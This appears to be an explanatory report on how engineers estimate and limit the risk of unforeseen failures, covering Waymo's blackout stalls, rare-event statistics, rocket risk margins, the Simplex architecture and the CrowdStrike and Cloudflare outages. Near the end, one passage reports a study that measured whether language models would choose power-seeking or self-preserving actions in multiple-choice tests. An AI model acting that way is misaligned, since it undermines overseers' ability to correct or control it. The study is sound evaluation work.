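Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing the number of stops with the number of vehicles. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles.

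The city identified 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo vehicles blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo told a hearing in March that the surge in requests had delayed both the helpers and the hotline. The helpers and the hotline therefore shared a cause of failure, because a blackout that strands vehicles also leads the emergency services to call about them.

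Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the vehicles had lost their mobile connection to the helpers. Waymo later said the requests had created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer vehicles, and they had worked in smaller outages. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

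Waymo called the combination of circumstances "a novel challenge". The city replied that widespread power cuts will happen, whatever a company calls them. It also cited an earlier warning from 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the same hotline without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

The outage most likely caused a capability-limit failure. No part of the vehicles is known to have broken, and Waymo knew about dark signals and had planned for them. Its mistake was to assume that helpers could still answer promptly when a large fleet met hundreds of dark signals at once. The failure would count as unforeseen by the developer if Waymo had never considered such a surge, but that is harder to accept because it had seen the same process in smaller outages.

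### How the queue grows

Such a system can quickly go from having spare helpers to having too few, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need help once an hour, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. That is 30,000 seconds of work per hour, enough to keep about 8 helpers busy. A company with 20 helpers on duty would have more than twice as many as it needs.

Then the power fails, and each vehicle asks ten times an hour.

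- Requests: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 an hour.
- Capacity: each helper can answer 120 an hour, so 20 helpers can answer 2,400.
- Backlog: it grows by 10,000 − 2,400 = 7,600 an hour.

After an hour at that rate, a new request would wait more than three hours. The company would need 84 helpers to keep up.

In practice the backlog would stop growing sooner, because a vehicle that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. The queue levels off when the moving vehicles send requests only as fast as the helpers can answer them. At ten requests an hour each, 240 moving vehicles send 2,400 an hour. The other 760 are standing still, and each waits about 19 minutes. If the confusion on the streets also doubled the time per request to a minute, 880 vehicles would be standing still, each for 44 minutes.

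The 20 helpers can handle up to 2.4 requests per vehicle per hour. On an ordinary day they would be idle more than half the time, and the company might reasonably conclude that it had too many. Waymo's actual handling time is not public, but if its 70 helpers also took 30 seconds per request and did nothing else, they could handle 2.8 requests per hour from each of 3,000 vehicles.

The order in which helpers answer requests also affects delays. Smith, a law professor, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause delays far beyond those due to a lack of staff. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. A helper who answers the oldest request first may help a vehicle that is still blocked, while the one at the front keeps waiting.

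### Planning for the limits of a fallback

Human helpers are a fallback with their own limits, which developers can test in advance. For remote assistance, developers need to know how many requests the staff can answer at once and what the vehicles will do when nobody answers. Counting requests on ordinary days is not enough, because in a blackout the whole fleet requests help at the same time. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and exercises with public agencies to test those plans.

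Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its vehicles request confirmation less often. In the example above, reducing requests is more effective than hiring. If the vehicles needed only a tenth as many confirmations, 9 helpers would be enough instead of 84. This relies on the vehicles being right without confirmation, so the developer has to check how often helpers used to answer "no".

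These changes apply to one cause of overload. On 4 July 2026, Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock around San Francisco's fireworks, which drew more than 100,000 people. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff "did not work as designed". In November, Waymo paused service in the city again after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

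A more general safeguard is an automatic response that needs no human help. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response wherever a failure develops within seconds. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. For a robotaxi, shutting down is simple only if there is somewhere to stop. According to Smith, a vehicle that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that relies on a person to take over. A vehicle that gets no answer within a set time could instead pull over before the junction, provided its developer has tested whether it can do so when hundreds of others are trying to do the same.

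## Estimating the risk from failures not yet seen

Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in several small power cuts before they failed in a large one. A clean record is some evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how much. They can also estimate the risk from failures that have not happened yet, either by counting how often new kinds of failure still appear or by looking at how far the makers of earlier systems underestimated those systems' risks.

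### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After such a record, an analyst can rule out with 95 per cent confidence any value of p that would have made it less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value follows in three steps:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
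- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Under the statistical rule of three, a developer whose monitor detects all of 300 injected camera faults can claim only that the monitor's miss rate is below 1 per cent.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

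That is the best case. If one person died during the test, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive 275 million miles before releasing their cars. A large commercial fleet can do so after release. At half a million trips a week, and assuming five miles per trip, Waymo would take about two years, but by then the public would already have been exposed to the risk the test was meant to measure.

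The formula also assumes that future miles will be like past ones, with the same software and the same mix of roads, weather and traffic. Miles driven before an update are evidence about the old version. The miles must also be independent, which is doubtful for a fleet running identical software. When seven Waymo vehicles drove into closed lanes on one day in May 2026, that was probably closer to one failure than to seven. Similarly, a thousand safe passes through one easy junction are much weaker evidence than a thousand safe passes through different junctions.

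Even if these assumptions hold, 95 per cent confidence means that cars exactly at the limit would have had only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, not that there is a 95 per cent chance the cars are safe enough. A clean record is also a weak basis for long-range predictions. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that a system with n failure-free trials completes another n without failure is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) therefore argues that the roughly 1,000 test flights of a new airliner need to justify only the first months of service by a small fleet, which supports staged release.

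Ordinary driving provides little evidence about rare dangers. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) discusses one remedy, importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then adjust the estimated crash rate to account for this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles and the vehicle crashes in 1 of every 1,000 such cases. Cut-ins then cause one crash every 10 million miles. Engineers who simulate only cut-ins would see about 30 crashes in 30,000 runs, while seeing that many on the road would take about 300 million miles of driving.

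Importance sampling saves less testing as situations become more complicated. Liu and Feng point out that its error can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most such tests cover simple scenes. Engineers must also know what to simulate. Importance sampling can measure how often a vehicle fails when another car cuts in, but it would not have revealed the problem with the wardrobe mirror.

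### Combining a record with prior knowledge

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it on the road. They may have verified its emergency brake separately. They can include such knowledge using Bayesian statistics, but they normally need a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify their choice of prior, and when failures are rare, the estimated risk depends heavily on that choice.

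Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their assessor is 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that the cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers. The least favourable distribution puts the remaining 10 per cent of the probability just above the human death rate, where a record without deaths is the weakest evidence against it.

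The odds that the cars are safe enough thus start at 9 to 1, and the assessor wants 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. Cars that meet the goal have about a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and cars just above the limit have about a 47 per cent chance. Such a record therefore multiplies the odds by 99/47, or about 2.1, which raises them to about the 19 to 1 the assessor wants.

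| Assessor's confidence in the goal before the test | Miles without a death needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| Kalra and Paddock's method, which uses no prior belief | 275 million |

A strong prior belief thus replaces about 200 million miles of driving, so it needs good evidence. The list of hazards behind it may be incomplete, as the warfarin clinic's lists were, and a developer who is confident about low sun for bad reasons would include that confidence in the prior belief. The method protects against assumptions the assessor didn't intend, but not against wrong beliefs. It also doesn't allow any claim stronger than the original goal, however far the cars drive.

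Zhao and colleagues also considered moving the cars to a new city after they had driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new city is no more dangerous needs no further driving. One who is 99 per cent sure needs about 19 million more miles, and one who is 80 per cent sure needs about 170 million. That last figure is higher than the figure for the first city because the assessor is relying on a vague comparison between the two cities instead of a strong belief about the cars.

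Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied a similar method to a change of season. Their assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult scenes make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenes provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scene adds less.

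Risk estimates also depend on the quality of the records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor cannot tell the false alarms from the missed dangers. The paper shows that even attempts to use such a log cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic results.

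### When surprises come in many kinds

Engineers can fix the failures they find in a test as well as count them. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018) illustrates this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with two imaginary fleets. Each fleet drives a billion test miles and meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first fleet has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, while the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

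Each fleet meets about 1,000 surprises during the test. With 100 kinds of surprise, each kind turns up about ten times, and the chance of missing any particular one is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If the engineers fix everything they have seen, almost no danger from these surprises remains. With 100,000 kinds, each has only about a 1 per cent chance of turning up. The engineers see and fix about 995 kinds, and more than 99,000 remain. After a billion miles of testing and nearly a thousand repairs, the fleet meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

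Koopman calls this kind of distribution a heavy tail. Its many kinds of rare event together account for much of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warns that a heavy tail could defeat any development process that consists of driving, failing and fixing.

A real developer does not know how many kinds of event exist, but can estimate the unseen share of the risk from the test record. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. An event that is the only one of its kind in the record would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such events therefore estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

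| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly 0 | about 990 |
| Estimated unseen share | about 0 | 990/1,000 = 99% |

The estimates agree with the true shares, although the formula uses only the test record. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the miles driven gives the rate at which new kinds appear. For the fleet with 100,000 kinds, this is 990 in a billion miles, or again about one every 1.01 million miles. A developer can track this rate during testing. If it hardly falls, more driving and fixing will not make the vehicle much safer, and the money is better spent on protection that works even if no one has described the event in advance.

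The result depends on what the developer counts as a kind of failure. The estimated unseen share is 100 per cent if incidents are recorded in so much detail that no two are alike, and near zero if they are all listed under "unusual obstacle". A practical rule is to count two incidents as the same kind if one repair would have prevented both. The estimate does not measure severity, and like the rule of three it applies only while conditions stay the same. Some risk can remain even when the estimate is zero, since a kind of failure that occurs once in 50 billion miles would probably not appear in a billion.

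Koopman's example assumes a heavy tail without showing that driving has one, and his slide on the subject puts a question mark after the term. The example also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If each of the 995 repairs also prevented 50 kinds that nobody had seen, about half of the 100,000 would be gone, and the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles. Some repairs do help with more than the failure that prompted them. After losing Columbia, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from small meteoroids and space debris.

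### How far calculations fall short

A fault tree adds up the risks its analysts listed, so its total is too low if they left some out or underestimated others. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned in its 2014 report that the actual risk of a new rocket and capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues used past programmes to estimate how large the gap tends to be.

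The main case Benjamin and colleagues study is the Space Shuttle. In 1982 a consulting firm judged the chance of losing the crew to be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A detailed model built after the Columbia accident puts the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight. Part of that difference is due to the firm's crude method, so for a fairer comparison Benjamin and colleagues removed from the later model what NASA had learnt from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The result represents what a careful analysis could have found at the time. The actual risk was about five times this estimate before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, and about three times the estimate before the 87th.

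The factor of five has two weaknesses. The later model includes only dangers discovered by then, so the true factor may be higher. NASA had also known about both the seals and the foam, so the factor mostly measures underestimated dangers and is better evidence about capability-limit failures than about unforeseen ones.

Other rockets also failed more often at first. Among 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1998, 21 of 75 early launches failed (28 per cent), counting the first five launches of each system that had made at least five. The failure rate over all launches was about 7 per cent. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to the records of the Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and the related Soviet rockets Molniya and Soyuz. In each case, the probability of loss falls by about 1.8 per cent per flight, which halves it after about 40 flights. They attribute the decline to a policy of removing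 each cause of failure as soon as it became apparent.

The Shuttle's risk declined unevenly. It fell by about 40 per cent after the redesign that followed the Challenger accident, but rose by about 80 per cent when a new way of applying foam increased debris strikes.

They used these histories to derive guidelines for a safety margin. The margin ratio is the risk from unknown and underestimated dangers divided by the risk from known ones.

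| Margin ratio | Conditions | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, familiar technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety, fairly hierarchical management, familiar technology | Atlas, first 75 flights |
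| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if it had had the improvements made after Columbia |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond experience | Molniya and Soyuz, first 75 flights |

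(In the row for Atlas, the published table says that the design "does involve" new technology. The rest of the sentence suggests that the word "not" is missing.)

Suppose a space agency accepts at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, and the margin ratio is 4, meaning that other risk is four times the known risk. The total risk is then five times the known risk, so the known risk may be at most 1/100 ÷ 5, or 1 in 500. A design with a calculated risk of 1 in 300 would have an estimated total risk of 1 in 60, which exceeds the limit even though the calculated risk alone is well within it.

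Benjamin and colleagues multiply the known risk by a ratio instead of adding a fixed amount, because many measures against known dangers also reduce unknown ones, as the Shuttle photographs did. But with a ratio, a team that overlooks known risk also gets a lower estimate of unknown risk. If the team misses half of the known risk and reports 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 500, multiplying by five gives 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 100. The guidelines try to prevent this by requiring a full analysis whose results are consistent with experience of similar systems, but nobody can check for that consistency when no closely similar system exists.

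### From rockets to other systems

The figure of 40 flights is uncertain even for rockets. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, examined the first two flights of new or heavily modified American rockets since 1980, excluding those from inexperienced makers. Of 151 launches, 15 failed. For a hypothetical new rocket, they estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 7 on the first flight, falling to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. At the rate of improvement in Benjamin and colleagues' curves, this tenfold drop would take nearly 130 flights.

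Cross and Vesely's estimate applies to a rocket that has had no failures, while the curves describe rockets that failed repeatedly and improved. But by the exact formula behind the rule of three, ten flights without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 26 per cent. The estimate of 1 in 75 therefore depends mainly on the history of other rockets, whose failures became rarer with experience and showed no clear pattern after about ten flights.

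Cross and Vesely also calculate the risk part by part. For example, nose-cone separation failed 3 times in 149 attempts. If the new rocket uses proven solid boosters and upper-stage engines, its estimated failure probability on the first flight falls from 13.4 to about 9 per cent. Calculating the risk by part is more informative than a single ratio for the whole when a system combines old and new parts.

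Nuclear power gives a ratio similar to the Shuttle's. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting in 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years. A major study in 1975 had predicted 1 per 20,000, so the actual rate was about four times as high. But with only three accidents, the data are consistent with a true factor anywhere from about 0.8 to 12. Records from aircraft equipment and US Army systems suggest factors of about 6 and 3. Benjamin and colleagues got these factors by halving the raw figures to allow for better technology, an adjustment they took from the Shuttle.

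Driverless cars are a harder case. Waymo's fleet makes 40 trips in less than a minute, and nobody would expect its risk to halve in that time. Rockets became safer because engineers investigated each failure and changed the design before many more flights. The equivalent for a software fleet is finding a fault, fixing it and releasing the update, and it is unclear how many trips one such cycle should count as. An update can also introduce new faults, so a mature system may become partly new again every few weeks. The threshold of 125 uses therefore has no obvious meaning for such a system.

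Even so, a new and complex system is probably several times as dangerous as its makers calculate, especially if they are in a hurry. A developer can replace the borrowed ratio with its own by comparing its past predictions with results. If its analyses predicted 4 serious incidents for earlier releases and 12 occurred, the margin ratio is (12 − 4)/4, or 2. This ratio is rough because it is based on so few incidents, but it comes from the same engineers and the same kind of system.

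### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models receive so many requests that even very rare failures matter. If a developer tests a model on 1,000 requests and sees no harmful answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three. At a billion requests a day, that rate would produce 3 million harmful answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) notes that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent once a model is in use.

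Language models have an advantage over cars in such tests, because developers can directly measure the small probability of a harmful answer, even if every answer they have seen was harmless. A model's answers involve chance, so the same request can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Developers can measure how likely the harmful answer is because the model calculates a probability for each possible next word. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such measurements to forecast how likely the most dangerous request in a large deployment would be to produce a harmful answer.

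Their method has three steps.

1. Measure the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each request in a test set.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and calculate −ln p for each. This number is large for unlikely behaviour and zero for certain behaviour.
3. Fit a power law to these ten values and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

The power law comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under this law, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold, which is a quarter in this invented example.

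| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance that it produces the harmful behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | about 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | about 1 in 50 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | about 1 in 18 | Forecast |

Low-risk requests are a concern as well as the worst one, because together they can make a harmful answer likely. If 100,000 requests each independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one such answer would be about 63 per cent.

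Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones.

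Most of the worst-request forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but some very large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The absolute error averaged under two percentage points, so the largest factors presumably occurred where both the forecast and the true value were close to zero.

The researchers also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions when a company gave it unusual standing instructions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test set had given the harmful choice a probability above 50%. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it acts freely.

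The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones, but people who want harmful answers change their requests when earlier ones fail. The forecast also depends on ten values, so a different test set can give a different result. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. The deployments in these tests were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set, so forecasts for billions of requests remain untested.

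Later studies have addressed parts of the problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 requests to forecast the worst-case risk in the other 70 per cent. The forecasts were reliable, but the test was easy. The set consisted of 309 questions, each worded in 25 ways, so a random split would put versions of the same question in both parts, and the unseen part was little more than twice the size of the part used. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce the computation needed to measure small probabilities by concentrating on half-finished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that their worst cases can be forecast better from a small sample of tasks.

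All these methods require someone to name the harmful behaviour first, since a computer must recognise it to measure its probability. They can show that a known danger is more likely than it seemed, but cannot forecast a behaviour that nobody has thought of. To estimate the risk from unforeseen behaviours, a developer could sort the surprises that users report by kind and count the kinds that have occurred only once.

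## Limiting the damage of failures nobody foresaw

An estimate of unseen risk gives a developer an idea of how much trouble to expect, but not what form it will take. The developer can still limit the harm. A delivery vehicle that takes every crossing at walking pace will injure people less badly when it fails to stop, whether the cause is a broken camera, low sun or two people carrying a mirror across the road. The severity of the injury depends on the vehicle's speed and hardly at all on why it failed to stop.

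### Measures that need no description of the failure

| Measure | What it bounds | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, energy, money or permissions | The harm that one action can do, or all actions in a given period | Many small actions that add up; a limit that the faulty software can change |
| Actions that can be undone | How long the harm lasts | Late discovery; loss of the information needed to restore the old state |
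| Isolation between parts | How far a failure spreads | Anything the parts share, such as a login system or an update |
| Spare time and capacity | How fast a disturbance turns into a loss | A surge larger than the reserve; managers who use up the reserve on ordinary work |
| A simple controller that takes over near a safety boundary | The states the system can enter | False sensor data; a boundary in the wrong place |

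Limits are the easiest of these to calculate. Reducing a vehicle's speed from 30 to 15 km/h cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Spending limits need more care. If an AI agent may spend at most $100 per payment and a fault makes it repeat a $100 payment every minute, it will spend $6,000 in an hour without breaking the rule. A second limit of $300 a day would stop it after three payments, as long as the agent cannot alter the program that enforces the limit.

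Designers can often make an action reversible by delaying its final step. An agent can move files to a folder that empties after 30 days, or schedule a payment for the next morning. A collision cannot be made reversible this way, so vehicles depend more on the other measures.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-performing software is often too complex to prove safe. The Simplex architecture lets such software run under the supervision of a simpler system. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to replace control software while a machine keeps running, and demonstrated it on semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

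Lui Sha, one of its inventors, explains the principle with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). He imagines a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that is proven correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the system always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

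It is harder to check whether a command to a machine is correct. Sha proposes checking instead whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. Suppose the delivery vehicle's simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 2 metres during the delay and 10 metres while braking. The complex software can control the vehicle freely until an obstacle is about 12 metres away, when the simple controller has to take over. If the engineers can prove only 4 m/s² of braking, this distance rises to 14.5 metres and the simple controller will take over more often. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the freedom of the complex software depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region from which the simple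 controller can recover.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network that balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the pendulum was upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller could recover. The simple controller took over when the index reached 1 or the network's output was late. The network regained control only once the index was below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. After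 a hard push, the network let the pendulum drift towards instability, and the simple controller brought it back. The two controllers ran on one chip but in separate virtual machines, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting the network's software would not reach the simple controller.

The prototype's monitor checked only the pendulum's current state. In principle, a single bad command could push the pendulum from inside the boundary to a state beyond recovery, so the monitor should also check the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues left out this check because computing time was limited and their boundary was conservative, and they never saw such a jump in their experiments.

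Simplex protects against unknown mistakes in the complex software, but not against mistakes in its own assumptions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, applies Simplex to vehicles. The safety layer finds obstacles with a laser scanner and simple geometry. Its guarantee assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away. The guarantee would not cover the wardrobe mirror and its moving carriers.

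Their simulations also show that the protection can stop a vehicle unnecessarily. They made the driving software overlook an obstacle and ran each case ten times. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the unprotected vehicle hit it every time and the protected one always stopped. When the obstacle was harmlessly beside the lane, the unprotected vehicle finished all ten trips, but the protected one finished only one because it usually braked to a halt. Letting the safety layer use the driving software's lane detection raised the number of finished trips to seven, but the protection then relied on that lane detection.

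A system in use on US fighter jets follows a similar principle, with the pilot in the place of the unverified software. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system pulls the aircraft up, whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. According to Air Combat Command, one requirement is that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. It therefore interferes little with the pilot, but this is possible only because hitting the ground is such a well-defined danger, and few AI agents have a boundary that clear.

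### Releasing changes in stages

A software update can put the same unknown defect on every machine in a fleet. In a staged release, the developer installs the update on a few machines, watches them, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. For example, a company with 10,000 machines might start with 100 of them for one day.

If the update crashes every machine, the company finds out after losing 1 per cent of the fleet. A defect that strikes once in a million machine-hours will almost certainly escape:

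- Length of the trial: 100 × 24 = 2,400 machine-hours.
- Expected number of occurrences: 2,400 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0024.
- Chance of at least one: 1 − e^(−0.0024), or about 0.24 per cent.

The company would have to run the trial for almost three and a half years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the defect. After full release, the defect would occur about once every four days. That rate is tolerable if the defect merely restarts one machine, but not if it kills someone. Staged release therefore mainly protects against simultaneous failure.

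The trial machines also have to resemble the others. If 50 of the 10,000 machines have an unusual set-up that the update breaks, a random sample of 100 has only about a 40 per cent chance of including one of them. Flying the F-22 only near its home base would not have revealed that its computers crash when it crosses the International Date Line.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it sent out new rules for detecting attacks, and computers that received them began to crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices. That was under 1 per cent of all Windows devices,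 but the update disrupted hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could set conditions on 21 pieces of data, and the program on each computer, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules and the tests accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the kernel, this crashed the whole computer. The automatic checker that approved the rule had been built on the assumption that all 21 values would be supplied.

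CrowdStrike released its software in stages, first on its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These safeguards did not apply to the detection rules, which the company treated as configuration data rather than code. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows computers in contact with CrowdStrike had returned to about 99 per cent of its earlier level.

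Cloudflare carries web traffic for its customers through data centres in hundreds of cities. Its software recognises bots with a machine-learning model, which reads the list of traits to consider from a file. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The software normally used about 60 traits and accepted at most 200, a limit set to control memory use. It crashed when the file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says that the file roughly doubled in size, which would give only about 120 traits, and does not explain the difference.) Exceeding the limit caused an outage because the software had no harmless way to respond, such as keeping the previous file.

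Engineers were making the database change gradually, but this did not help, because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. The network failed or recovered depending on which part of the database had produced the latest file. The engineers at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, but a backlog of login attempts then overloaded the page where customers manage their settings. Cloudflare's data centres in hundreds of cities protect it against losing a building, but they did not protect it against this failure because they all read the same file.

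Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software, and they failed differently. The newer one returned error pages. The older one let traffic through but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots turned away real people. This accidental difference spared some customers, since those on the older version who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

A second outage on 5 December affected 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the same weakness in both outages. The company released software in stages, but a configuration change reached 90 per cent of its servers within seconds.

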